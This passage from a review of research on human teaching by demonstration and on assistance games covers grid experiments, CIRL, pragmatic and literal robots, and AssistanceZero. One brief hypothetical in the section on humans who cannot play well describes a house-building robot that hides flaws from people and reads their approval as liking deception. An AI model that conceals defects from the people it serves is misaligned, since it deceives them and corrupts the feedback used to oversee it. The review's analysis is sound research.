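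For two of the goals, the model predicted that people would enter from the side that best distinguished the goal from the others more often when showing than when doing. The 59 participants in the analysis did this on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials when showing and 1.05 when doing. The difference is clear, but participants still took a less informative path about two times in five when showing, and they took the informative one about a third of the time when only doing the task.

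The model predicted no difference between showing and doing for the third goal, in the lower right of the grid, but people who were showing swerved more. They changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, compared with 0.26 for people who were doing. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal movement straight towards the goal, which would make sense because the grid did not allow diagonal moves and a zigzag is the closest thing to a diagonal line. The researchers noticed the swerving only when they looked at the paths, so the result needs a separate test.

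### Showing which tiles are safe

In the second experiment, 58 people taught something more complex than a goal: rules that a learner could use elsewhere. They crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow one worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe (a reward of 0) or dangerous (−2), which makes eight possible reward functions. Each person did one round with each function.

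All the participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them just did the task. The researchers told the other half that someone else would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that whatever this person won would be added to the participant's own bonus.

| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first such visit | 82% | 87% |
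| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The doing group took short routes, while the showing group passed through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. One step onto an orange tile could be a mistake, but someone who steps onto it four times is probably not losing 2 points each time. Ho and colleagues reanalysed the same paths in *Communication in Action* and found that a model that included an observer's beliefs explained the showing group much better than one without them, even when the simpler model was allowed more randomness. Adding the observer made no significant difference for the doing group.

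The two groups won about the same reward, but this is weak evidence of what people would give up to teach. Safe tiles were worth nothing and extra steps carried no penalty, so people lost only a little time by going back and forth.

In a later experiment in *Communication in Action*, demonstrating could lose participants points. The 80 participants lost one point for every step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green tiles could carry them over the next tile, with a chance of three in four if the green tiles were strong and one in four if they were weak. Participants who had to show a partner whether the tiles were strong or weak jumped more often than those who were just doing the task, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red.

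A risky jump can teach something even if it fails, because people are unlikely to try it unless they believe the tiles are strong. This works only if the observer thinks about what the jumper was trying to do. Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher whose imagined observer just counted successful jumps. That teacher jumped more than someone doing the task but didn't take more risks, so the participants probably expected their partners to reason about intentions.

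### What observers learned

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed new participants the 464 paths from the coloured-tile experiment. Each observer saw one path and judged whether each of the three colours was safe. Four people judged each path. Two of them were told that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe, and the other two were not told this. Observers gained 5 cents in bonus for each correct answer and lost 5 cents for each wrong one.

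Shown paths raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of about 1.5, and telling observers that the person was communicating raised them by a factor of about 1.14. For example, if an observer is correct 75 per cent of the time, a shown path would raise accuracy to about 82 per cent, and the instruction alone would raise it to about 77 per cent. The instruction showed no sign of helping more with shown paths than with ordinary ones.

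On a scale from 0 to 100, observers were 3.3 points more confident after a shown path and 3.6 points more confident if they had read that the person was communicating. The instruction raised their confidence about as much as better evidence did, but improved their accuracy much less.

In the experiment with jumping tiles, paths meant to teach more than doubled the odds that observers would correctly judge the tiles as strong or weak. Observers did equally well whether or not they knew that the person was trying to teach them. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpreting the paths better could add little accuracy, because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations already differed so much in quality.

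Most of the gain in these experiments thus came from the teacher, and little from the observer's interpretation. But the experiments probably understate what interpretation can add, because observers who read nothing about communication could still guess that the person was teaching. Seeing someone go back and forth over the same two tiles gave them good reason to. In the earlier work by Royka and colleagues, this kind of repetition made a movement look communicative. The experiments therefore compared people who knew about the teaching with people who may have worked it out, not pragmatic observers with strictly literal ones.

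Learners can interpret the same demonstration differently depending on its context. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely in which infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with their head. The adult's hands were either free or busy holding a blanket. When the adult first called the infant's name and got the infant's attention, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult ignored the infant, there was no detectable difference. An adult who could use a hand but deliberately shows an infant the head movement seems to be communicating that using the head matters. If the adult's hands are busy, they seem to be communicating only that the light is worth switching on.

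A machine can also learn from demonstrations meant to teach when its learning method doesn't account for teaching. Ho and colleagues gave the coloured-tile paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard method that assumes the person is only doing the task and looks for the reward function that makes the observed path most probable. The method came closer to the true rewards with paths meant to teach than with ordinary ones, whether the paths were made by people or by the models. When someone is only doing the task, a short route may not touch a purple tile at all, which leaves open whether purple is dangerous or just out of the way.

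It probably helped that the researchers in this test allowed only the goal tile to have a positive reward. Without that limit, an algorithm that takes behaviour literally could easily infer that someone who keeps returning to an orange tile enjoys it, when the person is only showing that it is safe. Other researchers have since used the same human paths to compare robots that interpret them in different ways.

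### Beyond small grids

All of these participants knew that they were supposed to teach, had time to think about it, and earned more if their partner did well. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, found that people deliberately taught by demonstration much less in a faster game. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects whose value depended on colour and shape. After each round, a teacher who could see the values replayed the round for the learner. The teacher's own score didn't count, so the teacher would have lost nothing by picking up a single object to show its value.

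Most teachers simply played for the highest score. Their totals did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone with the values in view, and the researchers found no clear teaching strategy in the rounds where teachers did worse than they could have. Their demonstrations still helped learners, who scored about 100 points on average, compared with 59 for people who had no teacher and 168 for people who could see the values. Learners found out that circles were good, but were less likely to learn that circles of one colour were worth much more than others. A teacher who collects every circle in a cluster doesn't show which colour is worth more. The short time limit may have kept teachers from planning more informative demonstrations, but the study did not vary the limit.

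Teachers also need to know which mistakes a learner is likely to make. In the grid tasks, the experimenters made this easy by having everyone who taught the coloured tiles practise with all eight reward functions, and by asking observers only to call each colour safe or dangerous. Everyday teachers aren't given a list of what the learner might be thinking. *When teaching breaks down* describes a simple task in which adults failed to teach beginners but were highly confident that they had succeeded. Their examples were good, but didn't rule out ideas that only a beginner would find plausible. In the number example, a teacher might similarly choose 2, 18 and 202 without realising that the learner is also considering "numbers that contain a 2 or an 8".

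When the learner is a robot, people may have even less idea of what makes a demonstration hard for it to learn from. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) found in simulation that even when every demonstration completed the task, variation in the path, timing or angle of contact reduced the robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. They then trained novices with augmented-reality guidance in a study with 20 people. Robots that learned from trained participants had higher success rates than robots that learned from untrained ones, by 63 percentage points on a task with blocks and 55 on a longer task. The improvement lasted after the guidance was removed, so people can learn to be better teachers for a particular machine.

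The participants in the grid experiments were teaching rewards that the experimenters had given them. This may be the most important limitation for an observer who wants to learn preferences. The participants knew exactly which tiles were safe and had no reason to hide it. A person showing a robot how they like their kitchen may not have decided where everything should go, and may tidy more carefully than usual because someone is watching. The experiments also gave teachers no chance to see what the learner had misunderstood and try again. Ho and colleagues mention such back-and-forth as future work, along with longer tasks and teachers who are unsure what the observer already believes.

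## Games in which the human knows the robot is learning

The teachers in the grid experiments taught because the experimenters paid them to. People with a household robot have a more ordinary reason to teach it, since it will be more useful if it knows what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds a game around this reason. Most researchers now call the game an *assistance game*.

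They began with two problems that arise if we run IRL on a person and give the resulting reward function to a robot. The first is that people's behaviour in the morning often reveals a desire for coffee, but we don't want the robot to want coffee too. This is easy to fix by giving the robot a permanent aim of increasing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The harder problem is that the fastest way to make coffee is usually not a good way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try for itself, even if the first cups are undrinkable, but standard IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

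### The rules of the game

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world. The human's preferences are a hidden quantity $\theta$, such as which of several meals they want. At the start, chance picks a state of the world and a value of $\theta$ from probabilities that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, see what the other did, and receive the same reward $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The team's score is the expected total:

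$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\pi^H$ and $\pi^R$ are the two players' policies.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though this formula doesn't reward either directly. The robot's later actions count towards the human's score and depend on what the robot believes about $\theta$, so the human gains by improving those beliefs whenever this leads the robot to act better, and the robot gains by paying attention. In Ho and colleagues' model of belief-directed planning, the modeller has to specify what the person wants an observer to believe. Here that goal follows from the shared reward, so the human has no reason to teach anything that would not change what the robot does.

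### One planner instead of two

Planning for two players who know different things is normally very hard, because each has to consider everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$, which the human knows and which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single imaginary coordinator who, like the robot, doesn't know $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule covering every possible preference, such as "chop tomatoes if you want soup and slice bread if you want a sandwich". The human follows the rule, and the coordinator uses Bayes' rule to learn about $\theta$ from the human's action.

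This is a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one agent plans without seeing the whole state. The reduction shows that the team can play optimally even if the robot remembers only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

The problem is still large, because the coordinator chooses among $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$ combinations at every step, where $|A^H|$ and $|A^R|$ are the numbers of actions available to the human and the robot, and $|\Theta|$ is the number of possible preferences. If each has four actions, there are 64 combinations with two possible meals and 4,096 with five.

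The optimal solution also assumes that the players can agree on a plan before the human learns $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is not feasible with real people, so the solution is best read as an upper limit on what a team could achieve.

### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why an expert's ordinary behaviour may not be the best demonstration. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

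A human who ignores the robot compares a reward of $2(1-\theta)$ for two staples, $2\theta$ for two paperclips and 1 for one of each. This human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. They might make one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, because all three options are then worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this behavior *demonstration by expert*.

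If a robot that expects an expert sees two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it should act on the average. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it responds to two paperclips by making 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5. Ninety of either kind would then be worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

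A human who foresees these replies is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. Making one of each is better than making two staples when

$$1 + 50 > 92(1 - \theta), \quad\text{or}\quad \theta > \frac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

and better than making two paperclips when $\theta$ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. At $\theta = 0.49$ the three choices look like this:

| Human makes | Reward now | Reward from the robot's reply | Total |
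|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50.0 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The human gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later by making one of each. So expert demonstration is not the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstration. Hadfield-Menell gives the full proof in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and concludes that we should expect experienced users of such systems to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly over those that bring immediate reward.

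The demonstration works here by leading the robot to believe that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5 when it is 0.49. The belief is slightly false, but the robot still makes what the human wants. If the robot later learns how this human reasons, it will infer from her making one of each that $\theta$ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, and its best reply will still be to make 50 of each. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form an *equilibrium*.

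Teaching adds little in this example. The teacher and the expert behave differently for only about a ninth of the values of $\theta$, and teaching raises the total, averaged over $\theta$, from 69 to about 69.3. A robot that could see $\theta$ would make 50 of each when $\theta$ is between 0.444 and 0.556, so the teacher's three possible demonstrations give the robot almost all the information it could use.

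### Teaching a robot that uses ordinary IRL

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a much larger benefit in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of the game, the human steers the robot around a grid. The robot then starts from a random position and moves on its own. Rewards depend on how close the robot is to several landmarks, and $\theta$ gives each landmark a weight between −1 and 1. The robot learns with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a person's chance of taking a path rises exponentially with the path's reward.

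Finding the perfect demonstration would take too long, so the simulated teacher used an approximation. Let $\phi(\tau)$ record how much time a path $\tau$ spends near each landmark, and let $\phi_\theta$ be the average record that this robot would expect from a person with preferences $\theta$. The teacher chooses the path with the highest value of

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

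The first term is the reward collected along the way. The second penalizes a path that would mislead the robot about $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much the penalty counts. In one example with two good areas, the teacher visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, which taught the robot little beyond where the best area was.

The researchers sampled 500 reward functions for tasks with 3 or 10 landmarks. They measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. They also measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones.

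| Demonstration | Regret, 3 landmarks | Regret, 10 landmarks | Error in rewards, 3 landmarks | Error in rewards, 10 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Teaching | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

With 10 landmarks, teaching removed almost three quarters of the regret but reduced the error in the inferred rewards by only about an eighth. The robot apparently learned what it needed to move well but remained wrong about much of the rest. This is consistent with the idea that shared reward gives the human a reason to teach only what matters for the robot's behaviour. However, a program played the human, so the experiment did not test whether people would teach this way.

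In a follow-up, the researchers varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, and found the lowest regret when it expected a moderate amount of noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish reward functions that share the same best path. In the two-café example, a robot that expects perfect behaviour couldn't learn from any demonstration how much worse the café on the right is. If the robot expects some noise, a teacher can show that the two cafés are almost equally good by sometimes going to the one on the right.

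### Cooking together

The 2016 solution required a human who never makes mistakes. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced this human with a Boltzmann-rational one who knows what the robot believes:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

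The new variable is $b$, the robot's current belief about $\theta$. An action's Q-value now takes into account what the robot will learn from the action and do as a result. The second line updates the robot's belief to $b'$ using the same probabilities. The value of an action therefore depends on how the robot interprets it, which in turn depends on the value. Fisac and colleagues solve for the value and the interpretation together, working backwards from the last step.

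A robot that updates in this way is *pragmatic*, because it assumes that the human chooses actions partly to teach it. A *literal* robot assumes that the human acts as if nobody were watching. The mathematics resembles Shafto and colleagues' theory of teaching, but their teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing, while the human here wants a practical result, such as dinner, and teaches only to get it.

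In one simulated kitchen, the human wants tomato soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. She can't make soup alone because only the robot can purée tomatoes. On her second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot infers that she would have added spinach by now if she wanted salad, and switches to soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions never infers that she wants soup.

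Fisac and colleagues also compared pairs of players in games with four recipes. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal.

| Human's rationality | Expert human and literal robot | Teaching human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps at $\beta = 1$, presumably because the human's actions are too erratic to carry a message.

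*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve these games. The imaginary coordinator had to consider every rule that the human could follow. But the human knows $\theta$, so once the planner has fixed how the robot would respond to each human action, it can calculate what a human with each possible $\theta$ would do. The planner then only has to choose among the robot's own actions. With four actions each and five meals, this cuts the number of options at each step from 4,096 to 4. The method also works for an imperfect human, such as a Boltzmann-rational one, as long as the human's choice probabilities depend on the Q-values.

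In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in under half a second.

The solutions again included waiting as a signal. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins by preparing meat. If the human adds bread, the robot can't tell which meal she wants, since both need it. In the optimal solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have added tomatoes for soup.

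The comparison between pairs of players changes both the human's teaching and the robot's interpretation, so it can't show which one produces the benefit. Malik and colleagues separated the two by mixing the players in a game with four recipes. When the human taught, a pragmatic robot made the right meal 96 to 100 per cent of the time. A literal robot that expected a perfect expert did as well, at 97 to 100 per cent, but one that expected a noisy expert was right only 75 per cent of the time. All the robots did worse when the human wasn't teaching. As in the experiments with coloured tiles, most of the gain came from the human's teaching.

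Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers told participants that one was a "student" that expected them to teach it and the other an "observer" that learned by watching. The student did clearly better in the hardest game, which had five recipes, but no better in games with two to four. Ten people preferred the student, although its label may have influenced them. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described picking ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that people may teach without being asked to, but ten of the participants had a technical background and all 12 knew the robots were learning.

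### More than one way to understand each other

Teaching can work under several conventions, and the mathematics doesn't always determine which one people will use. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or red button to ask for a blue or red object. If the person and the robot both expect the blue button to mean the red object, that works as well as matching the colors, and neither has a reason to change.

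The same can happen with office supplies. Suppose both players expect two staples to mean "make paperclips". At $\theta = 0.9$ the human makes two staples, worth 0.2, and the robot replies with 90 paperclips, worth 81. The total is 81.2, compared with 82.8 under the natural convention. But if only the human switched, making two paperclips worth 1.8, the robot would reply with 90 staples worth 9. Hadfield-Menell proves more generally that two players can be in an equilibrium with teaching while another pair of strategies would serve them better. A robot that solves the game therefore also has to guess which solution the person has in mind. Fisac and colleagues suggest that it should favour the solutions people find most obvious.

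### Building houses with over $10^{400}$ possible goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft and the assistant doesn't know what the house should look like. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses a point. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block (counting air), so there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals.

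Laidlaw and colleagues made the problem manageable by fixing a model of how people build and training only the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. A widely used reinforcement learning method still performed poorly. Early in training, the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. With extra help from the researchers, it built at most 7 per cent of the house.

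AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. In an assistance game, this search depends on what the person will do next and how many points each move will earn, which are both unknown in advance. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the person's next action and the type of block that belongs at each position, and uses these predictions in the search. With the same model of a person, it built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's own building actions from 200 to 158.

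The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues compared models that pursue reward with models that imitate recordings of five people building houses.

| Model of a person building alone | Error in predicting real actions (cross-entropy) | House finished after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% |
| Trained with AlphaZero to maximise reward | 6.85 | 97% |
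| Imitation of recorded people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The two reward-pursuing models built far too fast and predicted real actions badly, and assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other models. These results are a serious problem for the Boltzmann-rational model of humans in a task of realistic size, even though the same assumption made the kitchen games solvable. The researchers trained their final assistant with the model that combined imitation and planning.

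They then tested it with 16 people, each of whom built the same house alone and with each of three helpers: the new assistant, an assistant trained only by imitation, and an expert human. On average, participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained one and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

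Breaking that block is partly direct action, since the block was in the wrong place, but it also shows the assistant how high the walls should be. AssistanceZero doesn't use a theory of teaching to infer this. In half of the recordings, people were building with a human helper who couldn't see the plan, so the human model could learn any teaching they did. But the model stays fixed during training, so the assistant can't anticipate changes in how people teach as they get to know it.

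People who are busy with a task may not do much deliberate teaching. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people assemble pizzas with a robot that learned from their ordinary actions as well as the feedback buttons they pressed. In simulation, using both sources improved the robot's estimates of preferences, and there was a similar trend among real users.

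### One round of reasoning about teaching

A much smaller game shows what a literal robot can fail to learn. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one more, either at the side or on top. One shape, the low one, needs both of the remaining blocks at the side, while the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

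| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if the human wants the low shape | Reward if the human wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability that the human wants the low shape. A literal robot expects a human who wants the low shape to place a block at the side, and one who wants the L to choose either position equally often, because both are correct. If the human places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the low shape becomes

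$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the highest probability the robot can assign to the low shape, because the calculation assumes that the human never makes a mistake, and the human has no better evidence to offer. The robot will help to build the low shape only if this probability exceeds one half, which requires $b$ to be above 1/3. With $b = 0.2$, the probability is at most 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes an L. If the human instead puts a block on top, the robot is certain that they want the L and completes it with a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that the human cannot correct it, since they get an L whatever they do.

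One round of reasoning about teaching removes the ceiling. Imagine a human who expects a literal robot that usually picks the better reply but sometimes the worse one. With $b = 0.2$ and a rationality parameter of 1, this robot answers a block at the side with another at the side 34 per cent of the time, and answers a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. The human can then work out the expected rewards:

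| Human's block | Expected reward if they want the low shape | Expected reward if they want the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L now has a reason to put the block on top, because the robot is more likely to reply correctly. Someone who wants the low shape still puts it at the side. A pragmatic robot that expects the human to reason this way, and to do so without error, takes a block at the side as proof that they want the low shape, however small $b$ was. It completes whichever shape the human wants. (It would also build the wrong shape for someone who wanted the L and had simply put a block at the side without thinking about the robot.)

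The argument works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never did and $b$ were below 1/3, it would build an L in every case, and the human would have no reason to prefer either position. If the robot is nearly perfect, the human has only a slight reason to prefer one, and must choose with exponentially greater precision to act on it. Noise in the human's choices also weakens the signal. In the example above, the pragmatic robot's probability for the low shape rises to only 0.31 if the human has $\beta = 1$, and to 0.71 with $\beta = 5$.

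Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and sending it loses the human nothing, a single round is enough for the team to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block task meets these conditions because a person who wants the L can put the first block in either position without losing points. The office-supply game doesn't, because at $\theta = 0.49$ the human has to give up 0.02 to send the message. The proof covers only the easiest cases of teaching, and the researchers tested it only on the toy block task, without human participants.

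### When the human cannot play well

In 2016, participants in a colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, raised a more basic objection. The robot interprets the human's actions as optimal play even if it has other evidence that the human cannot play optimally.

Their example is a person who wants to solve a mathematical puzzle but needs a hint. The robot knows the answer and knows that the person can't solve the puzzle without help. But the optimal move for someone who wants the solution is to write it down, so when the person gives up, the robot concludes that they didn't want to solve it. If giving a hint takes any effort at all, the robot never gives one.

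Allowing for random mistakes, as both Fisac et al. and Malik et al. do, doesn't solve this problem. Their human chooses actions according to Q-values calculated with full knowledge of what each action leads to, so the robot still treats giving up on a valuable puzzle as a large and therefore unlikely mistake. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the person wants the solution, and expects someone who wants it to give up 1 per cent of the time. After the person gives up, the robot puts the probability that they wanted it at about 1 per cent. If the solution is worth 10 and a hint carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot stays silent.

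A model of the human learned from data can do better. If recordings show that 95 per cent of people who want the solution give up without a hint, giving up is almost no evidence about what a person wants. The probability that they want the solution falls only from 50 to 49 per cent, and the hint is well worth giving. AssistanceZero can use such a model because it needs only predictions of what people do, optimal or not. Hadfield-Menell also studies a game in which the human doesn't know at first which of several options is best and has to find out with the robot's help. The two can learn as fast as possible if the human's actions encode what the human has seen, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot interprets the code differently.

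The same answer works for another of the MIRI examples, in which a robot builds houses and can hide their flaws. People approve the houses because they can't see the flaws. A robot that assumes optimal play concludes from their approval that they like being deceived. One that predicts their behaviour correctly would expect approval whether or not they like being deceived, and so would learn nothing from it. But the data for such a model is much harder to collect. Laidlaw and colleagues could learn how people pursue a goal because they had assigned the goals themselves, and nobody can assign people their views on deception.

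A third example remains a problem even with perfect predictions. Some people have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. When offered all three, the person in the example picks C half the time, B a third of the time and A the rest. The robot considers only two reward functions, one ranking B first and the other ranking C first, and showing all three options takes slightly more effort than showing two. So it shows only B and C, the person picks B, and the robot becomes confident that B is the favourite. The game requires a single reward function, but none fits this person.

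## Whether to read behaviour as teaching

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching it, which helps only when that is true. Someone making dinner may be demonstrating the recipe to the robot or just cooking. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared the damage done by taking a teacher's behaviour literally with the damage done by treating ordinary behaviour as a lesson. Earlier work on assistance games had favoured pragmatic robots, but Milli and Dragan concluded from a short theorem and a reanalysis of human demonstrations that a literal robot is the safer choice.

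### Keeping to the pavement

In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, since both are equally good. If it is forbidden, the human keeps to the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person keep to the pavement. A literal robot's probability that the grass is allowed is then

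$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A pedagogic human who is allowed to walk on the grass always does, because only that would show the robot that it is allowed. A pragmatic robot that sees the person on the pavement therefore assigns a probability of 0 to walking on the grass being allowed. If the person walks on the grass, both robots are certain that it is allowed.

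Each robot makes mistakes when the human isn't the kind it assumes. The pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is forbidden when a literal human just happened to take the pavement. The literal robot still assigns a one-in-three probability to the grass being allowed, even after a teacher has done all she can to show that it isn't.

To see what these errors can lead to, suppose crossing the grass is worth 3 to the person if it is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and going round is worth 0. If the probability that crossing is allowed is 1/3, crossing has an expected value of 1/3, so the literal robot crosses whatever it has seen the person do, while the pragmatic robot crosses only if the person did.

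| Human | Robot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.75 |

### A three-line proof

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come out in this order, allowing for ties, in any game in which the human and the robot share a payoff. Let $U$ be the average payoff of a pair, with the human named first. Then

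$$U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic})$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- The pragmatic robot is the best possible response to a pedagogic human, so a literal robot can't do better with that human.
- A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, because teaching the robot is meant to improve on ignoring it.
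- The literal robot is the best possible response to a literal human, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that human.

The payoff can be the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the reward function. The robot has to respond perfectly to the human it expects, but the human can be irrational in any way, as long as her teaching doesn't make the literal robot do worse.

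### How many people have to teach

The theorem implies that a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. But part of the literal robot's lead comes from having a better teacher, and a designer can choose only the robot.

If we compare robots with the same human, either mistake can be the worse one. In the grass example, a literal robot does 0.5 worse than a pragmatic one when the human is teaching, while a pragmatic robot does only 0.25 worse than a literal one when the human is literal. The pragmatic robot is therefore better on average if more than a third of people teach.

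The theorem does support the literal robot for a designer who knows nothing about the users and wants the best guarantee. A literal robot earns at least as much with a human who teaches as with a literal human. A pragmatic robot can guarantee only what it earns with a literal human, which is never more than a literal robot earns with one. A designer who has some idea of how many users teach can do better by using that information.

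The block task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how much the necessary share can vary. When the literal robot initially gives the low shape a probability $b$ below 1/3, it always completes an L. It earns 2 if the person wanted the L and 0 otherwise, so it averages $2(1-b)$ with either kind of human.

The pragmatic robot always earns 2 with a teacher. With a literal human it earns 2 if the person wants the low shape. If the person wants the L, they put their block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wrong shape, so the average is 1. Over both goals, the pragmatic robot earns $2b + (1-b) = 1+b$ with a literal human. If a share $q$ of people teach, the pragmatic robot is better when

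$$2q + (1-q)(1+b) > 2(1-b), \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{1-3b}{1-b}$$

This is a calculation from the published payoffs, and neither paper reports it. It assumes that people make no mistakes and that those who want the low shape are as likely to teach as those who want the L.

| Robot's initial probability for the low shape | Share of people who must teach |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 78% |
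| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 14% |

When $b$ is above 1/3, the two robots act alike and the share of teachers doesn't matter. Below 1/3, the rarer the pragmatic robot thinks the low shape is, the more teachers it needs, because a block at the side is then more likely to come from someone who wants an L and isn't thinking about the robot.

### People who were trying to teach

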